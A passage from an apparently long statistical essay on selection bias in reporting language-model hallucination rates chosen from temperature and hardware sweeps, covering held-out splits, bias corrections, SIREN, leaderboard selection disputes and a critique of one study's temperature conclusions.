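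The reply also assumes that customers get the recommended setting. Under Artificial Analysis' rule, a laboratory's recommendation overrides the standard temperature, and the hallucination rate makes up 5% of the company's widely quoted Intelligence Index. A laboratory would therefore have a reason to recommend whichever setting scores best, even if its own products used another. Accepting only recommendations that the laboratory has published for customers and uses in its own service would guard against this. With open-weight models, customers may still get a different setting, because whoever hosts the model can choose the temperature.

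A default setting also doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate. Google's stated reasons for keeping Gemini 3 at a temperature of 1.0 concern looping and reasoning performance, and a temperature that works well for mathematics may be mediocre for getting a model to admit that a document contains no answer. On the second view, the published rate should still be the one measured at the default, because customers who keep the default will encounter any extra fabrication it causes.

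Reporting the rate at ordinary settings is least useful to a company that has tuned its own settings. It uses neither the common setting nor the default, so if the tuning worked, the ordinary rate will overstate how often its system fabricates. The company also can't quote the lowest rate from its own trials without correction, because choosing a setting for its low rate biases that rate downward.

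## The case for choosing on one set of questions and reporting on another

On the third view, a company is right to tune its settings but should measure the chosen setting on questions it did not use to make the choice.

If $\hat s$ is the setting that won on the old questions and $\hat p'$ is a rate measured on independent new ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p'_{\hat s}\mid \hat s]=p_{\hat s}$$

The tester chose the setting $\hat s$ before seeing any results on the new questions, so the rate measured on those questions is right on average, as it would be for a setting fixed in advance.

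For years, researchers who train models have trained many versions, chosen the best on validation data and reported its score on separate test data. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) describes this as the usual practice. Roig chose the best settings but did not test them on a separate set of questions.

### Splitting the probes

The simplest version takes three steps:

1. Before running anything, divide the probe questions at random into two parts. Repeats of a question must stay in the same part.
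2. Run every setting on one part and pick the setting with the lowest fabrication rate.
3. Run that setting on the other part and report the rate it gets there.

Here is an invented example with 200 probes, each asked once at four temperatures.

| Temperature | Fabrications in first 100 probes | Fabrications in second 100 probes | Rate on all 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 8.0% |
| 0.4 | 5 | 8 | 6.5% |
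| 0.7 | 8 | 6 | 7.0% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 9 | 9.5% |

Temperature 0.4 has the lowest rate on the first half, 5%, so the tester reports its rate on the second half, 8%. A tester who used all 200 probes both to choose and to report would have chosen the same temperature but reported 6.5%. The tester needs only the 8% from the second column, and the other figures are there for comparison. If the tester had collected those too and switched to 0.7 because it had only six fabrications, the second half would have become part of the choice, and an unbiased rate would require a third set of probes.

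The cost is precision. The standard error of a rate $p$ measured on $n$ independent questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Halving the number of questions makes the standard error about 41% larger. With a true rate of 7%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points on 200 questions and 2.6 on 100. The choice also rests on fewer questions, so the tester is more likely to pick a setting that isn't the best. But the split does save runs, since the example needs 500 answers instead of 800.

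For the models that fabricate least, half a question set may be too small. If Roig asked 126 probe questions eight times each, GLM 4.5's 12 invented answers at its best setting could have come from as few as two questions. If a random split put both in the same half, the reported rate would be 0% or 2.4%, depending on which half the tester reported on.

Generating new questions is better than splitting a small set, and with RIKER a new set of probes requires only running the models on it. New documents would be a stricter test than new questions about the old documents, because a setting might suit the particular documents as well as the questions.

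When new questions are expensive, a tester can use each half once for choosing and once for reporting. In the example, temperature 0.7 has the lowest rate on the second half, at 6%, and its rate on the first half is 8%. The average of the two held-out rates is therefore 8%, and it draws on all 200 probes. But the average covers two different temperatures, so it describes the result of using 100 probes to pick whichever of four temperatures has the lowest rate, not the rate at any one temperature.

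### Correcting the minimum

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, keep the lowest error rate and add an estimate of its bias. In cross-validation, a researcher divides the data into $K$ groups, trains a model on all but one group, tests it on the group left out, and repeats this for every group and every value of a tuning parameter. The researcher then chooses the value with the lowest overall error, which tends to be too low as an estimate of the error on new data.

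A sweep of a finished language model involves no training, so the groups are just groups of probes. Let $e_k(s)$ be the fabrication rate at setting $s$ in group $k$, $\hat s$ the winner over all groups and $\hat s_k$ the winner within group $k$. The estimated bias is

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[e_k(\hat s)-e_k(\hat s_k)\right]$$

This is the average gap, within each group, between the overall winner's rate and the rate of that group's own winner. In the table, the two halves can serve as the groups. Temperature 0.4 has the lowest rate in the first half, so the gap there is zero, and it is two points above the lowest rate in the second half. The average gap is one point, so the corrected rate is 6.5 + 1.0 = 7.5%.

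The correction needs no new runs, and it worked well in Tibshirani and Tibshirani's main example, which used the activity of 4,718 genes to tell tumour samples from healthy tissue. The lowest cross-validation error was 4.7%, but the error on separate test data was 8%. The correction added 2.7 points, giving an adjusted error of 7.4%. Over 100 repeats, the adjusted error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

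The correction can also add too much. In simulations with 40 samples and no real pattern to find, the true error was 50%. One classifier's lowest error averaged 43.0%, and the correction raised it to 57.7%. Tibshirani and Tibshirani suspected that the cause was the small size of the groups, which had four samples each, and doubling the size brought the figure down to 52.4%. The estimated bias can never be negative, so the correction raises the reported rate even when there is little bias to remove. In a simulation with plenty of data, it raised an error of 25.7% to 27.9%, when the test error was 26.0%. Fresh questions are better if a tester can get them. The correction is more useful for someone rereading an old sweep, if its author published the results for each question.

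### Reporting how many settings the tester tried

A tester who tries fifty settings has more chances of a good result than one who tries four. Dodge and colleagues propose reporting the best score a researcher should expect after a given number of tries. They worked with hyperparameters, which are choices a researcher makes before training a model, such as the learning rate, and assumed that the researcher draws them at random.

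Let $V$ be the score of one randomly drawn setting, with higher scores better. If $V_n^*$ is the best of $n$ such scores, Dodge and colleagues estimate its average as

$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*]=\sum_v v\left(\hat P(V\le v)^n-\hat P(V<v)^n\right)$$

where $\hat P$ is the share of the settings actually tried. The formula works because the best of $n$ independent draws is at or below $v$ only if every one of them is.

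The example's four temperatures avoided fabrication on 90.5%, 92.0%, 93.0% and 93.5% of the probes. With one random try, the expected best is their mean, 92.3%. With two tries it is 92.9%, and with four it is 93.3%. The figure for four tries is slightly below the observed best of 93.5% because random tries can repeat a temperature and miss the best one.

Which model scores higher can depend on the number of trials each one gets. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression, a simple statistical method, and a small neural network on a task of rating the sentiment of film reviews. Logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, but the neural network did better with more. A reader who could run only five trials would not have learned this from a report that gave only the best of 50.

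Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average, and proposed averaging the best score over every distinct group of $n$ settings instead. For two tries in the example, that gives 93.1% instead of 92.9%. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, found that the random choice of which settings to try causes much more error than the choice of formula. Two random samples of 25 trials from the same search led to different conclusions about whether one type of neural network ever beat another, so they worked out confidence bands for the whole curve.

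Such a curve for hallucination rates would let a reader compare two models in Roig's study after the same number of tries, even though the study's grids are uneven. But his temperatures and platforms form a fixed grid, so the curve would describe a user who picks settings from that grid at random. It also doesn't remove selection bias, because the scores still come from the questions used to choose the best setting.

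### SIREN

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) combines held-out questions with a way to calculate the uncertainty that selection adds. The method, SIREN (Selection-aware Inference for Repeated-split EvaluatioN), is for testers who have used software to search through many prompts or other model configurations.

The search has to be finished before SIREN begins. The tester freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside a pool of questions that the search never used. (For a temperature sweep, the shortlist could simply be the cells of the grid.) The procedure is then as follows:

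1. Split the pool at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
2. Score every candidate on the scoring part and turn the scores into weights.
3. Score the candidates on the held-out part and take the average using those weights.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weights come from the softmax formula that turns a language model's token scores into probabilities, with a parameter $\tau$ in place of the temperature. A small $\tau$ therefore gives nearly all the weight to the leading candidate. Zhang and colleagues use weights because, when two candidates are close, the outright winner changes from split to split, and the usual calculation of a confidence interval doesn't account for that variation. In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 89.8% of the time in the worst case when SIREN picked outright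 winners. With softmax weights, they contained it between 93.7% and 96.0% of the time.

SIREN computes its intervals with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary with a different sample of questions. It works out how much each question contributed to the final score. A question contributes directly when it is in the held-out part, and indirectly when it is in the scoring part and shifts the weights. SIREN then multiplies the contributions by random numbers, adds them up, and repeats this 2,000 times. The spread of the totals gives the interval, without any new answers from the model.

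SIREN estimates how well a selection rule performs on fresh questions. The rule scores the shortlisted candidates, then deploys one at random, with the softmax weights as probabilities. SIREN does not estimate the performance of the top-scoring candidate. It also does not cover the whole tuning process, because its guarantees take the finished search and its shortlist as given.

The choice of $\tau$ determines how strongly the weights favor the best setting. The main experiments set it to 1, and because the scores lie between 0 and 1, even large differences between candidates then barely change the weights. On the first half of the example's probes, the four temperatures avoided fabrication 91%, 95%, 92% and 90% of the time. With $\tau = 1$, the best gets 25.8% of the weight and the worst 24.5%, while with $\tau = 0.01$ the best gets 93%. SIREN with $\tau = 1$ would therefore report something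 very close to the plain average over the sweep, and a company that intends to run only its best setting would want a much smaller $\tau$.

#### What the tests found

The clearest evidence is a simulation in which every candidate had the same true accuracy, about 59.6%, so any apparent advantage was luck. Picking the candidate that scored best on a 500-question test and reporting its score on the same questions inflated the result by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. SIREN's bias stayed within 0.4 points throughout.

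Zhang and colleagues also compared two equally good systems with different numbers of candidates, each tested on its own sample of questions. With same-data reporting, the system with more candidates won in 71% to 88% of trials, depending on the numbers of candidates. With SIREN, neither system ever won, but a win required that two confidence intervals not overlap, which is a much stricter standard than comparing two scores.

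The results with real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. When the winning prompts were scored on the same questions used to choose them, they scored well above SIREN's target, by 5.2 points on average for maths with one search method and the smallest budget. But that target is nearly an average over the shortlist, and the best candidate should beat the average even without luck.

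When they instead compared each method with a target based on its own rule, same-data reporting was off by an average of only 0.22 points, SIREN by 0.24, and a single split, as in the procedure above, by 1.28. This is weaker evidence against splitting than it appears, because the comparison favours methods that use every question. The "fresh" questions were redrawn from the same table of results that supplied the winning score, so luck in the original sample of questions counted as real performance. The test does show how imprecise a single split can be.

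In one experiment resembling Roig's sweep, Zhang and colleagues tested 18 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.8 for a model writing short programs, kept the ten that did best on 100 development tasks, and evaluated those on 64 others. With the smaller search budget, results from a single split averaged within 0.12 points of SIREN's target, but individual results typically missed it by more than four points, compared with 1.4 points for SIREN.

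All these tests measured accuracy, not hallucination. The mathematics works for any score between 0 and 1, including the share of probes on which a model did not fabricate. But the intervals depend on having many questions, and a model that fabricates on 1% or 2% of 126 probes produces very few failures.

### Audits of self-improving systems

Selection bias can grow much larger when a system keeps choosing on the same questions. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the software kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a small selection set. They also scored the final instruction on 600 other questions.

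In a study whose design Hu and Tang fixed in advance, the score on the selection set exceeded the held-out score by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. They also restarted a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, from an instruction that was already good. With 16 selection questions, the model seemed to gain 12.5 points at sorting questions by type and 14.1 at sorting bank customers' queries, but on the held-out questions it lost 2.2 points on one task and gained nothing on the other.

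Hu and Tang ran a small audit, scoring the starting instruction and the current one on 64 questions that the loop had never used for selection. The audit took about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. It removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. The remaining error is still about as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

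Holding questions back did not lead to better choices, however. In one version, the software chose a rewrite on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. Loops with this check ended 1.6 points below those that kept the apparent winner without it, a difference that could be chance. Fresh questions make the reported figure less biased, but they may not improve the choice.

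These loops are a more extreme case than a temperature sweep, because they reuse their questions for up to 20 rounds and because rewriting an instruction can change a model's answers more than changing the temperature does. Like Zhang and colleagues, Hu and Tang measured accuracy, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the bias is in a table of fabrication rates.

### The rate still belongs to a tuned setting

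Fresh questions remove the selection bias from the best-case rate, but the rate still applies only to the setting the tester chose. In the example, the held-out 8% is a fair estimate for someone who runs the model at 0.4. If the maker's default is 1.0, most users will get the rate at 1.0, which a larger held-out set tested at 0.4 would not measure.

Also running the default setting on the reporting questions takes one more pass and shows how much the tuning achieved. On the first half of the probes, lowering the setting from 1.0 to 0.4 appeared to halve the fabrication rate, from 10% to 5%. On the second half, the same change reduced the rate from 9% to 8%.

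## How far the lowest measured rate falls below the true one

A tester could avoid paying for fresh questions if the lowest rate in a sweep were already close to that setting's true rate. The gap between the two depends on how many settings the tester tried, how many answers the tester collected from each, how similar the settings are, and how much the settings' true rates differ.

### Deriving the bias

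The lowest measured rate is never above the measured rate at any one setting, so on average it cannot exceed the lowest true rate. It is too low on average if another setting sometimes has a lower measured rate than the truly best one by luck. Otherwise, the two are equal on average.

Some of the gap between a sweep's average rate and its best-case rate may still be a genuine improvement. Write $\bar p$ for the average true rate over the settings and $\hat s$ for the winner. Then

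$$\bar p-\mathbb{E}[\hat p_{\hat s}]=\underbrace{\left(\bar p-\mathbb{E}[p_{\hat s}]\right)}_{\text{real part}}+\underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}[p_{\hat s}]-\mathbb{E}[\hat p_{\hat s}]\right)}_{\text{noise part}}$$

The real part is how far the winning setting's true hallucination rate is below the average setting's, and a user who adopts that setting keeps this improvement. The noise part is how far the winning setting's measured rate falls below its true rate, and this part does not recur on fresh questions.

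The noise part is easiest to calculate when all $k$ settings have the same true rate $p$, because the real part is then zero. Suppose each measured rate is

$$\hat p_s=p+\sigma\left(\sqrt{\rho}\,Z+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\varepsilon_s\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard error of each rate and $\rho$ is the correlation between the measured rates of any two settings. $Z$ is luck that all the settings share, and $\varepsilon_s$ is luck that affects setting $s$ alone. If both follow a standard normal distribution, then

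$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_s\hat p_s\right]\approx p-c_k\,\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

The constant $c_k$ is the average value of the largest of $k$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for four settings, 1.42 for eight and 1.63 for twelve. It is only 2.25 for fifty, so the first few settings cause most of the bias.

### A worked example

Suppose a model fabricates on 6% of probes at all 12 settings, and a tester collects 100 independent answers at each. The standard error of each measured rate is $\sqrt{0.06\times0.94/100}$, or 2.4 percentage points. If the settings are uncorrelated, the formula predicts a lowest rate of about 2.1%.

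The normal distribution is only a rough fit for counts this small. If $X$ is the number of fabrications in $n$ answers, the exact figure is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_s\hat p_s\right]=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}P(X\ge j)^k$$

Under the binomial distribution, the lowest rate in such a sweep would average about 2.5%. A best-case table would therefore report, on average, less than half the model's true rate, even though no setting is better than the others. The lowest rate would be 3% or less in 84% of such sweeps, and 6% or more in fewer than one in a thousand.

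| Settings, all with a true rate of 6% | Expected lowest rate, 100 answers each | Expected lowest rate, 1,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7% | 5.2% |
| 8 | 2.9% | 5.0% |
| 12 | 2.5% | 4.8% |

The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so ten times as many answers cut it to about a third. With 12 settings, getting it under half a percentage point would take about 6,000 independent answers per setting.

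In practice, settings differ at least a little. Suppose their true rates are normally distributed with a mean of 6% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the tester again collects 1,000 answers at each of 12 settings. The expected lowest measured rate is then 4.5%, but the setting that produced it has a true rate of 5.5% on average. About 0.5 points of the 1.5-point gap between the lowest measured rate and the 6% mean reflect a real difference between settings, and the other point is noise. With 10,000 answers per setting, the gap would shrink to about 0.9 points, but four-fifths of it would be real. A larger test therefore tends to report a higher minimum rate while choosing a better setting.

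### Why shared questions reduce the bias

Testers normally ask the same questions at every setting. If those questions happen to be easy, the measured rates all fall together, which lowers the minimum without changing how the settings rank. The formula represents this shared effect as $Z$. It averages out to zero over many possible question sets, so it adds uncertainty to the best-case rate without biasing it.

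At a correlation of 0.9, the factor $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ is 0.32, which reduces the bias as much as collecting ten times as many answers at uncorrelated settings would. In the example with 100 answers, the expected lowest rate would rise from about 2% to 4.8%.

The same reasoning applies to companies that privately test many versions of a model and submit only the best to a leaderboard. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how large a lead must be before such a search can no longer plausibly explain it. In their scenarios, the threshold for 27 correlated versions is the same as for between 5 and 19 independent ones. The equivalent number depends on how correlated the versions are, which outsiders can't observe.

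It is also easy to measure the wrong correlation. Yang and Chen compared five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model on two tests, a general exam with 14,042 questions and a maths test with 1,319. Pooled over all the questions, the versions' answers had a correlation of about 0.90. But the score that ranked the versions gave the two tests equal weight, so the smaller test produced about 91% of its random variation, and the versions agreed much less on maths. The correlation of the ranking score was only 0.46. Using 0.90 in the formula would make the bias look less than half its real size. (When they resampled whole exam subjects instead of single questions, the correlation of the score rose to 0.92, so even the choice of what counts as random matters.)

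For a sweep, the relevant correlation is between the fabrication rates at different settings. A model may give the same answers at two temperatures to nearly every ordinary question and still differ on the probes, where it may admit ignorance on one run and make something up on another.

### How many probes did Roig use?

Applying this to Roig's best-case table requires the number of probe questions, which the main text of his March study doesn't give. The count of 126 assumed so far, with each probe asked eight times for 1,008 answers per setting, is a fairly confident inference from his percentages.

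If a setting produced 1,008 answers, its fabrication rate must be a whole number divided by 1,008. Of the 35 best-case rates at 32K that Roig lists, 32 match such a fraction to two decimal places, while an arbitrary percentage would match only about one time in ten. The three exceptions are all Llama models, and a few missing answers would explain them. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B's rate of 26.51% is 267 out of 1,007. At 128K, all 26 rates fit a total of 1,440 answers, or 180 probes asked eight times.

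GLM 4.5's 3.19% at 128K would then be 46 invented answers in 1,440. In his data statement, Roig promises to provide the test sets and raw outputs on the website of his employer, Kamiwaza. Counting the probes in those files would show whether 1,440 is correct.

#### Eight runs are not eight times the questions

The 1,008 answers come from only 126 questions, so they are not independent. A model that invents an answer to a probe once will probably do so again. At temperature 0, the repeats may be nearly identical.

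Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation due to the choice of questions (data noise) from the variation due to the model answering the same question differently each time (prediction noise). If a tester asks $N$ questions $r$ times each, the standard error of the rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac1N\left(V_{\text{data}}+\frac{V_{\text{prediction}}}{r}\right)}$$

More runs reduce only the prediction noise. Two models can both fabricate on about 1.6% of 126 probes and still have different standard errors. If one has the same small chance of fabricating on every probe, its repeats are independent and its standard error is 0.4 points. If the other always fabricates on two of the probes and never on the rest, its standard error is 1.1 points, yet its rate would be the same in every run, which can give a tester false confidence.

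All of the data noise adds to the uncertainty of a single rate, but only the part that differs between settings adds to selection bias. Questions that are hard at every setting give none of them an advantage. If the questions happen to suit one setting, repeating the runs won't remove its advantage. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, prediction noise usually adds more uncertainty to the difference between them than data noise does. If that is also true of two settings of one model, Roig's eight runs removed a good deal of the bias, at least at temperatures above 0.

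#### The likely bias in the best-case table

The correlation between Roig's settings has not been published, so the best available estimate is a range. The table shows the expected bias for a model with the same true rate at all eight settings (four temperatures on two platforms).

| True fabrication rate | 1,008 independent answers, uncorrelated settings | 1,008 independent answers, correlation 0.9 | Repeats all identical (126 answers), correlation 0.9 |
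|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0.6 points | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 6% | 1.1 points | 0.3 points | 1.0 points |
| 26% | 2.0 points | 0.6 points | 1.8 points |

The first and last columns are close because treating the repeats as independent understates the bias by about as much as treating the settings as uncorrelated overstates it.

Qwen3 235B had rates of 24.01% and 21.63% on the two identical NVIDIA servers, which hints that the noise is towards the upper end of these ranges. The difference is 24 answers out of 1,008, the same as if three probes had changed outcome in all eight runs. It implies that chance gives each server's rate a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, compared with 1.3 if all 1,008 answers were independent. But one pair of servers is weak evidence, and Roig may have picked this pair because the gap was large.

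For GLM 4.5, a bias of 0.2 to 0.6 points is large compared with its lowest reported rate, 1.19%. The model's rates at temperature 0 were 1.59% and 1.88% on the two platforms. If its true rate were 1.6% at all eight settings, the expected lowest rate would be between 1.1% and 1.4%. Chance alone could explain why the lowest rate is below those at temperature 0, and the table gives no good reason to think that any setting reduces GLM 4.5's true rate to 1.19%.

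For the median model, with a rate of around 26%, the bias is larger in percentage points but hardly matters, because inventing an answer to 28% of probes is about as serious a problem as inventing one to 26%. The bias is largest relative to the rate itself for the models that fabricate least, which is probably part of the reason their best-case rates differed proportionally most from their rates at temperature 0.

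### Unequal searches

The bias is larger for models that a tester tries at more settings, so it affects rankings more than it would if it were the same for every model.

Suppose two models both have a true hallucination rate of 6% at every setting, and a tester runs one at 4 settings and the other at 12, with 1,000 independent answers per setting. The expected lowest measured rate is 5.2% for the first model and 4.8% for the second. If all 16 measurements are equally noisy and uncorrelated, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so the model with 12 settings has the lowest measured rate about three times in four.

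A worse model can also appear better if it is tested at more settings. If one model has a true rate of 5.5% and is tested at one setting, and another has a true rate of 6% and is tested at 12, the second model's lowest measured rate will be below the first model's measured rate about four times in five.

Roig's study has 72 pairs of model and document length, and his temperature analysis covers 90 combinations of model, length and platform, so the average pair ran on 1.25 platforms. With four temperatures per platform, that makes five settings per pair, compared with twelve in a full grid. The Intel server did only 248 runs, which is fewer than eight full sets at 32 runs per set (four temperatures with eight runs at each).

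Second place in the best-case table at 32K may depend on how many settings each model was tested at. GLM 4.5 Air is second with 3.37%, which matches its rate on the AMD servers at temperature 0. On the NVIDIA servers at the same temperature, its rate was 5.70%, higher than the 5.06% that put MiniMax M2.1 third. MiniMax M2.1 does not appear in Roig's comparison of the NVIDIA and AMD platforms, so it probably ran on only one of them and had half as many chances at a low rate. GLM 4.5 Air may well be the better model, but a fair comparison would test both at the same settings. First place is safer, since GLM 4.5 leads by more than two points.

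### Minimum error rates in data with nothing to find

Medical statisticians measured this bias long before anyone tested a language model at different temperatures. They were choosing among many classification methods to predict diseases from the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, generated at least 1,000 artificial datasets for each simulation. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 gene measurements unrelated to class, so any classifier would be wrong half the time on new samples. They tuned a classifier on each dataset by cross-validation, kept the setting with the lowest error, and tested it on 20,000 new samples.

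The lowest error averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids classifiers and 41.7% for support vector machines. Both types were wrong on 50% of the new samples, as expected. For each type, the lowest error was more than 20 percentage points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

Varma and Simon also give an argument for why this is so common. If all $K$ settings have the same true error, and each measured error is equally likely to land above or below it, the chance that at least one lands below it is $1-(1/2)^K$. That is 94% for 4 settings and 99.98% for 12. The calculation assumes independent measurements, so similar settings would lower the chance.

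An error rate of 50% measured on 40 independent samples has a standard error of 7.9 points. The 12.2-point bias for shrunken centroids is about what the formula predicts for ten uncorrelated settings, and the 8.3-point bias for the support vector machine is about what it predicts for four. Varma and Simon searched a grid of values for two of the support vector machine's parameters, which means many of those settings must have behaved almost identically. The match is only rough because cross-validation errors are not independent.

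The biases are large because the samples were small and the error rate was 50%. With 1,008 independent answers and a true rate of 1.5%, the 12.2-point bias would fall to about 0.6 points.

Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, removed the signal from real gene data by shuffling the labels that marked each tissue as cancerous or normal. They tried 124 variants of ten standard methods on the shuffled data. Over 20 shuffles of a set of 62 colon tissues, the median lowest error was 31%, while the median error over all the variants was 43%. For 102 prostate tissues, the corresponding figures were 41% and 52%.

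Part of the 12-point gap in the colon data reflects real differences between the variants, not noise. About two-thirds of those tissues were tumours, so a classifier that always answered "tumour" would be wrong only 35% of the time. Variants that tended to answer "tumour" therefore had a lower true error than the others, though they had learned nothing about genes. The prostate tissues were almost evenly split, so the 41% there is almost entirely due to luck.

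Choosing among the ten methods caused more of the bias than tuning any one of them did. The correlation term would predict this, since different methods make different mistakes. A sweep that also varies the prompt or the reasoning mode may therefore be more biased than one that only varies the temperature, even with the same number of settings.

Boulesteix and Strobl suggest printing the lowest error next to the lowest error from shuffled data. For the colon tissues, those figures would be 11% and 31%. A tester could adapt the idea to a sweep by randomly swapping answers between settings, separately for each probe and keeping the repeats together, then recording the lowest rate. Repeating this many times shows roughly how low the minimum would go if the setting made no difference. This also accounts for the number of settings and their correlation without the tester having to estimate them.

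### The same bias on language-model leaderboards

A leaderboard also selects the best of many noisy scores, but from different models instead of different settings. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated that this inflates the top score by 0.09 to 3.86 points across 14 benchmarks, and by more than one point on seven of them.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of the 173 entries tied for first with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues estimate that this top score is inflated by 0.9 points. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

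Their method reruns the contest on random samples of the tasks:

1. Draw about 270 of the 500 tasks at random, allowing repeats.
2. Rank all the models on that sample, and record how far the winner's score exceeds its own score on the full set.
3. Do this 5,000 times, average the excess, and scale it down to allow for the smaller sample.

To check the method, they picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. On average across the benchmarks, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after. The same procedure would work for a sweep if the tester kept the result of every question at every setting. The procedure resamples tasks but does not resample each model's recorded answers, so the tester should keep all repeats of a probe together.

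### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

The best-known argument about this bias concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that some companies could test many versions of a model there in private and publish the rating of only the best. They found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4. Academic laboratories had none in the period they examined. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.)

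In a simulation, Singh and colleagues showed a weaker family of models overtaking a stronger one because its maker submitted the best of several versions while the other company submitted only one. They also ran a test on the real site, where two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

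Arena, the organisation behind the site, disputed the size of the effect. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage fades as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap.

The overlap shows that a 17-point difference between identical models is unsurprising, but such differences cause selection bias. A company would gain from publishing the higher rating even if the difference was not statistically significant. If the intervals of about ±21 points are 95% intervals, each rating had a standard error of about 11 points. The formula then gives an expected inflation of 6 points for the better of two copies and 24 for the best of 50. Arena's figure of 11 is lower, possibly because its simulated ratings were based on more votes than the two copies received.

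The larger disagreement is about what should count as bias in a simulation. Singh and colleagues simulated the best rating among a growing number of versions and reported a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. (The summary at the start of the same section gives about 100 points from testing 10.) Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this mixes true differences between versions with luck in the voting, and argues that finding the best version is part of a benchmark's purpose. The simulated gain depends heavily on how much the versions truly differ, which Singh and colleagues had to assume.

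That objection is right about the real part of the gain. If a company tests 20 versions and releases the one that is truly best, its customers benefit, but only if they receive the version that earned the rating. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the model on the leaderboard was the one a company sold. Unequal access is also a problem whether the gain is real or due to luck, because a company that can test only one version gets neither kind of gain.

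Arena's strongest point is that new votes keep arriving. Like fresh questions, these votes had no influence on which version the company chose. Arena promised that if more than ten models were in private testing in parallel, it would mark a released model's rating as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. If the rating still includes 2,000 votes from before the release, about half the original bias will remain when Arena removes the label, and it will keep shrinking as more votes arrive. The bias in a printed best-case table stays the same until someone runs the chosen settings on new probes.

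## How much temperature, hardware and other choices change fabrication

Changing the temperature or hardware usually moves the fabrication rate by a couple of percentage points at most. Turning on reasoning or web search, or rewriting the prompt, can move it by tens of points, but Roig's sweep varied only temperature and hardware.

### Temperature

Roig ran 90 combinations of model, document length and platform at four temperatures. A temperature above 0 gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48 of them (53%), and temperature 0 did in the other 42. He concludes that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

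The count doesn't support that conclusion, because it compares three temperatures combined against one. If temperature had no effect and there were no ties, each temperature would give the lowest rate in about a quarter of the 90 combinations, so the three higher ones together would do so in 67 or 68. They did so in only 48, an average of 16 each. Temperature 0 did so in 42, nearly twice its expected share. Unless one of the higher temperatures accounted for at least 42 of the other 48, temperature 0 was the most likely to give the lowest rate.

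That doesn't prove that temperature 0 reduces fabrication, either. The 90 combinations aren't independent tests, because many involve the same model. How Roig counted ties could matter a little. Temperature 0 may also have the lowest rate more often just because its results are noisier. Its eight runs are nearly identical, so averaging them removes less noise, and a noisier result is more likely to be the lowest (and the highest) of the four. But this effect is too small to explain the count. Even if the rate at temperature 0 had twice the standard error of the others, it would be the lowest about 35% of the time, which is well below 47%.

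A count of wins also doesn't show how large they are. Roig gives fabrication rates across temperatures for only one model, DeepSeek V3.1. With 32,000 tokens of documents on NVIDIA hardware, its rate rose from 6.35% to 8.43% as the temperature increased. With 128,000 tokens on AMD hardware, it rose from 7.71% at temperature 0 to 9.79% at 1.0. Both are increases of about two percentage points.

For the other models, the closest available measure of the size of the effect is the gap between the lowest fabrication rate and the rate at the most accurate setting. At 32K, the median model's rate is 25.8% in the best-case table and 26.0% at its most accurate setting. The average gap is half a percentage point, and 14 of the 35 models have no gap. Only seven have a gap of more than one point, and the largest is 3.5 points, for Llama 3.1 70B.

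These small gaps may understate how much the settings matter, because both rates come from settings that Roig selected for good results. Overall accuracy includes the probe questions, so a setting with few fabrications has an advantage on both measures. A fair estimate of the typical rate would need the mean over all the settings, which Roig does not report. However, Lewis's later averages are mostly within about a point of Roig's minimums, which suggests that the mean would not be far from the minimum for most models.

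Fan and colleagues tested temperature more directly on HalluHard, their benchmark of long answers with citations. They ran one model at three temperatures and another at two.

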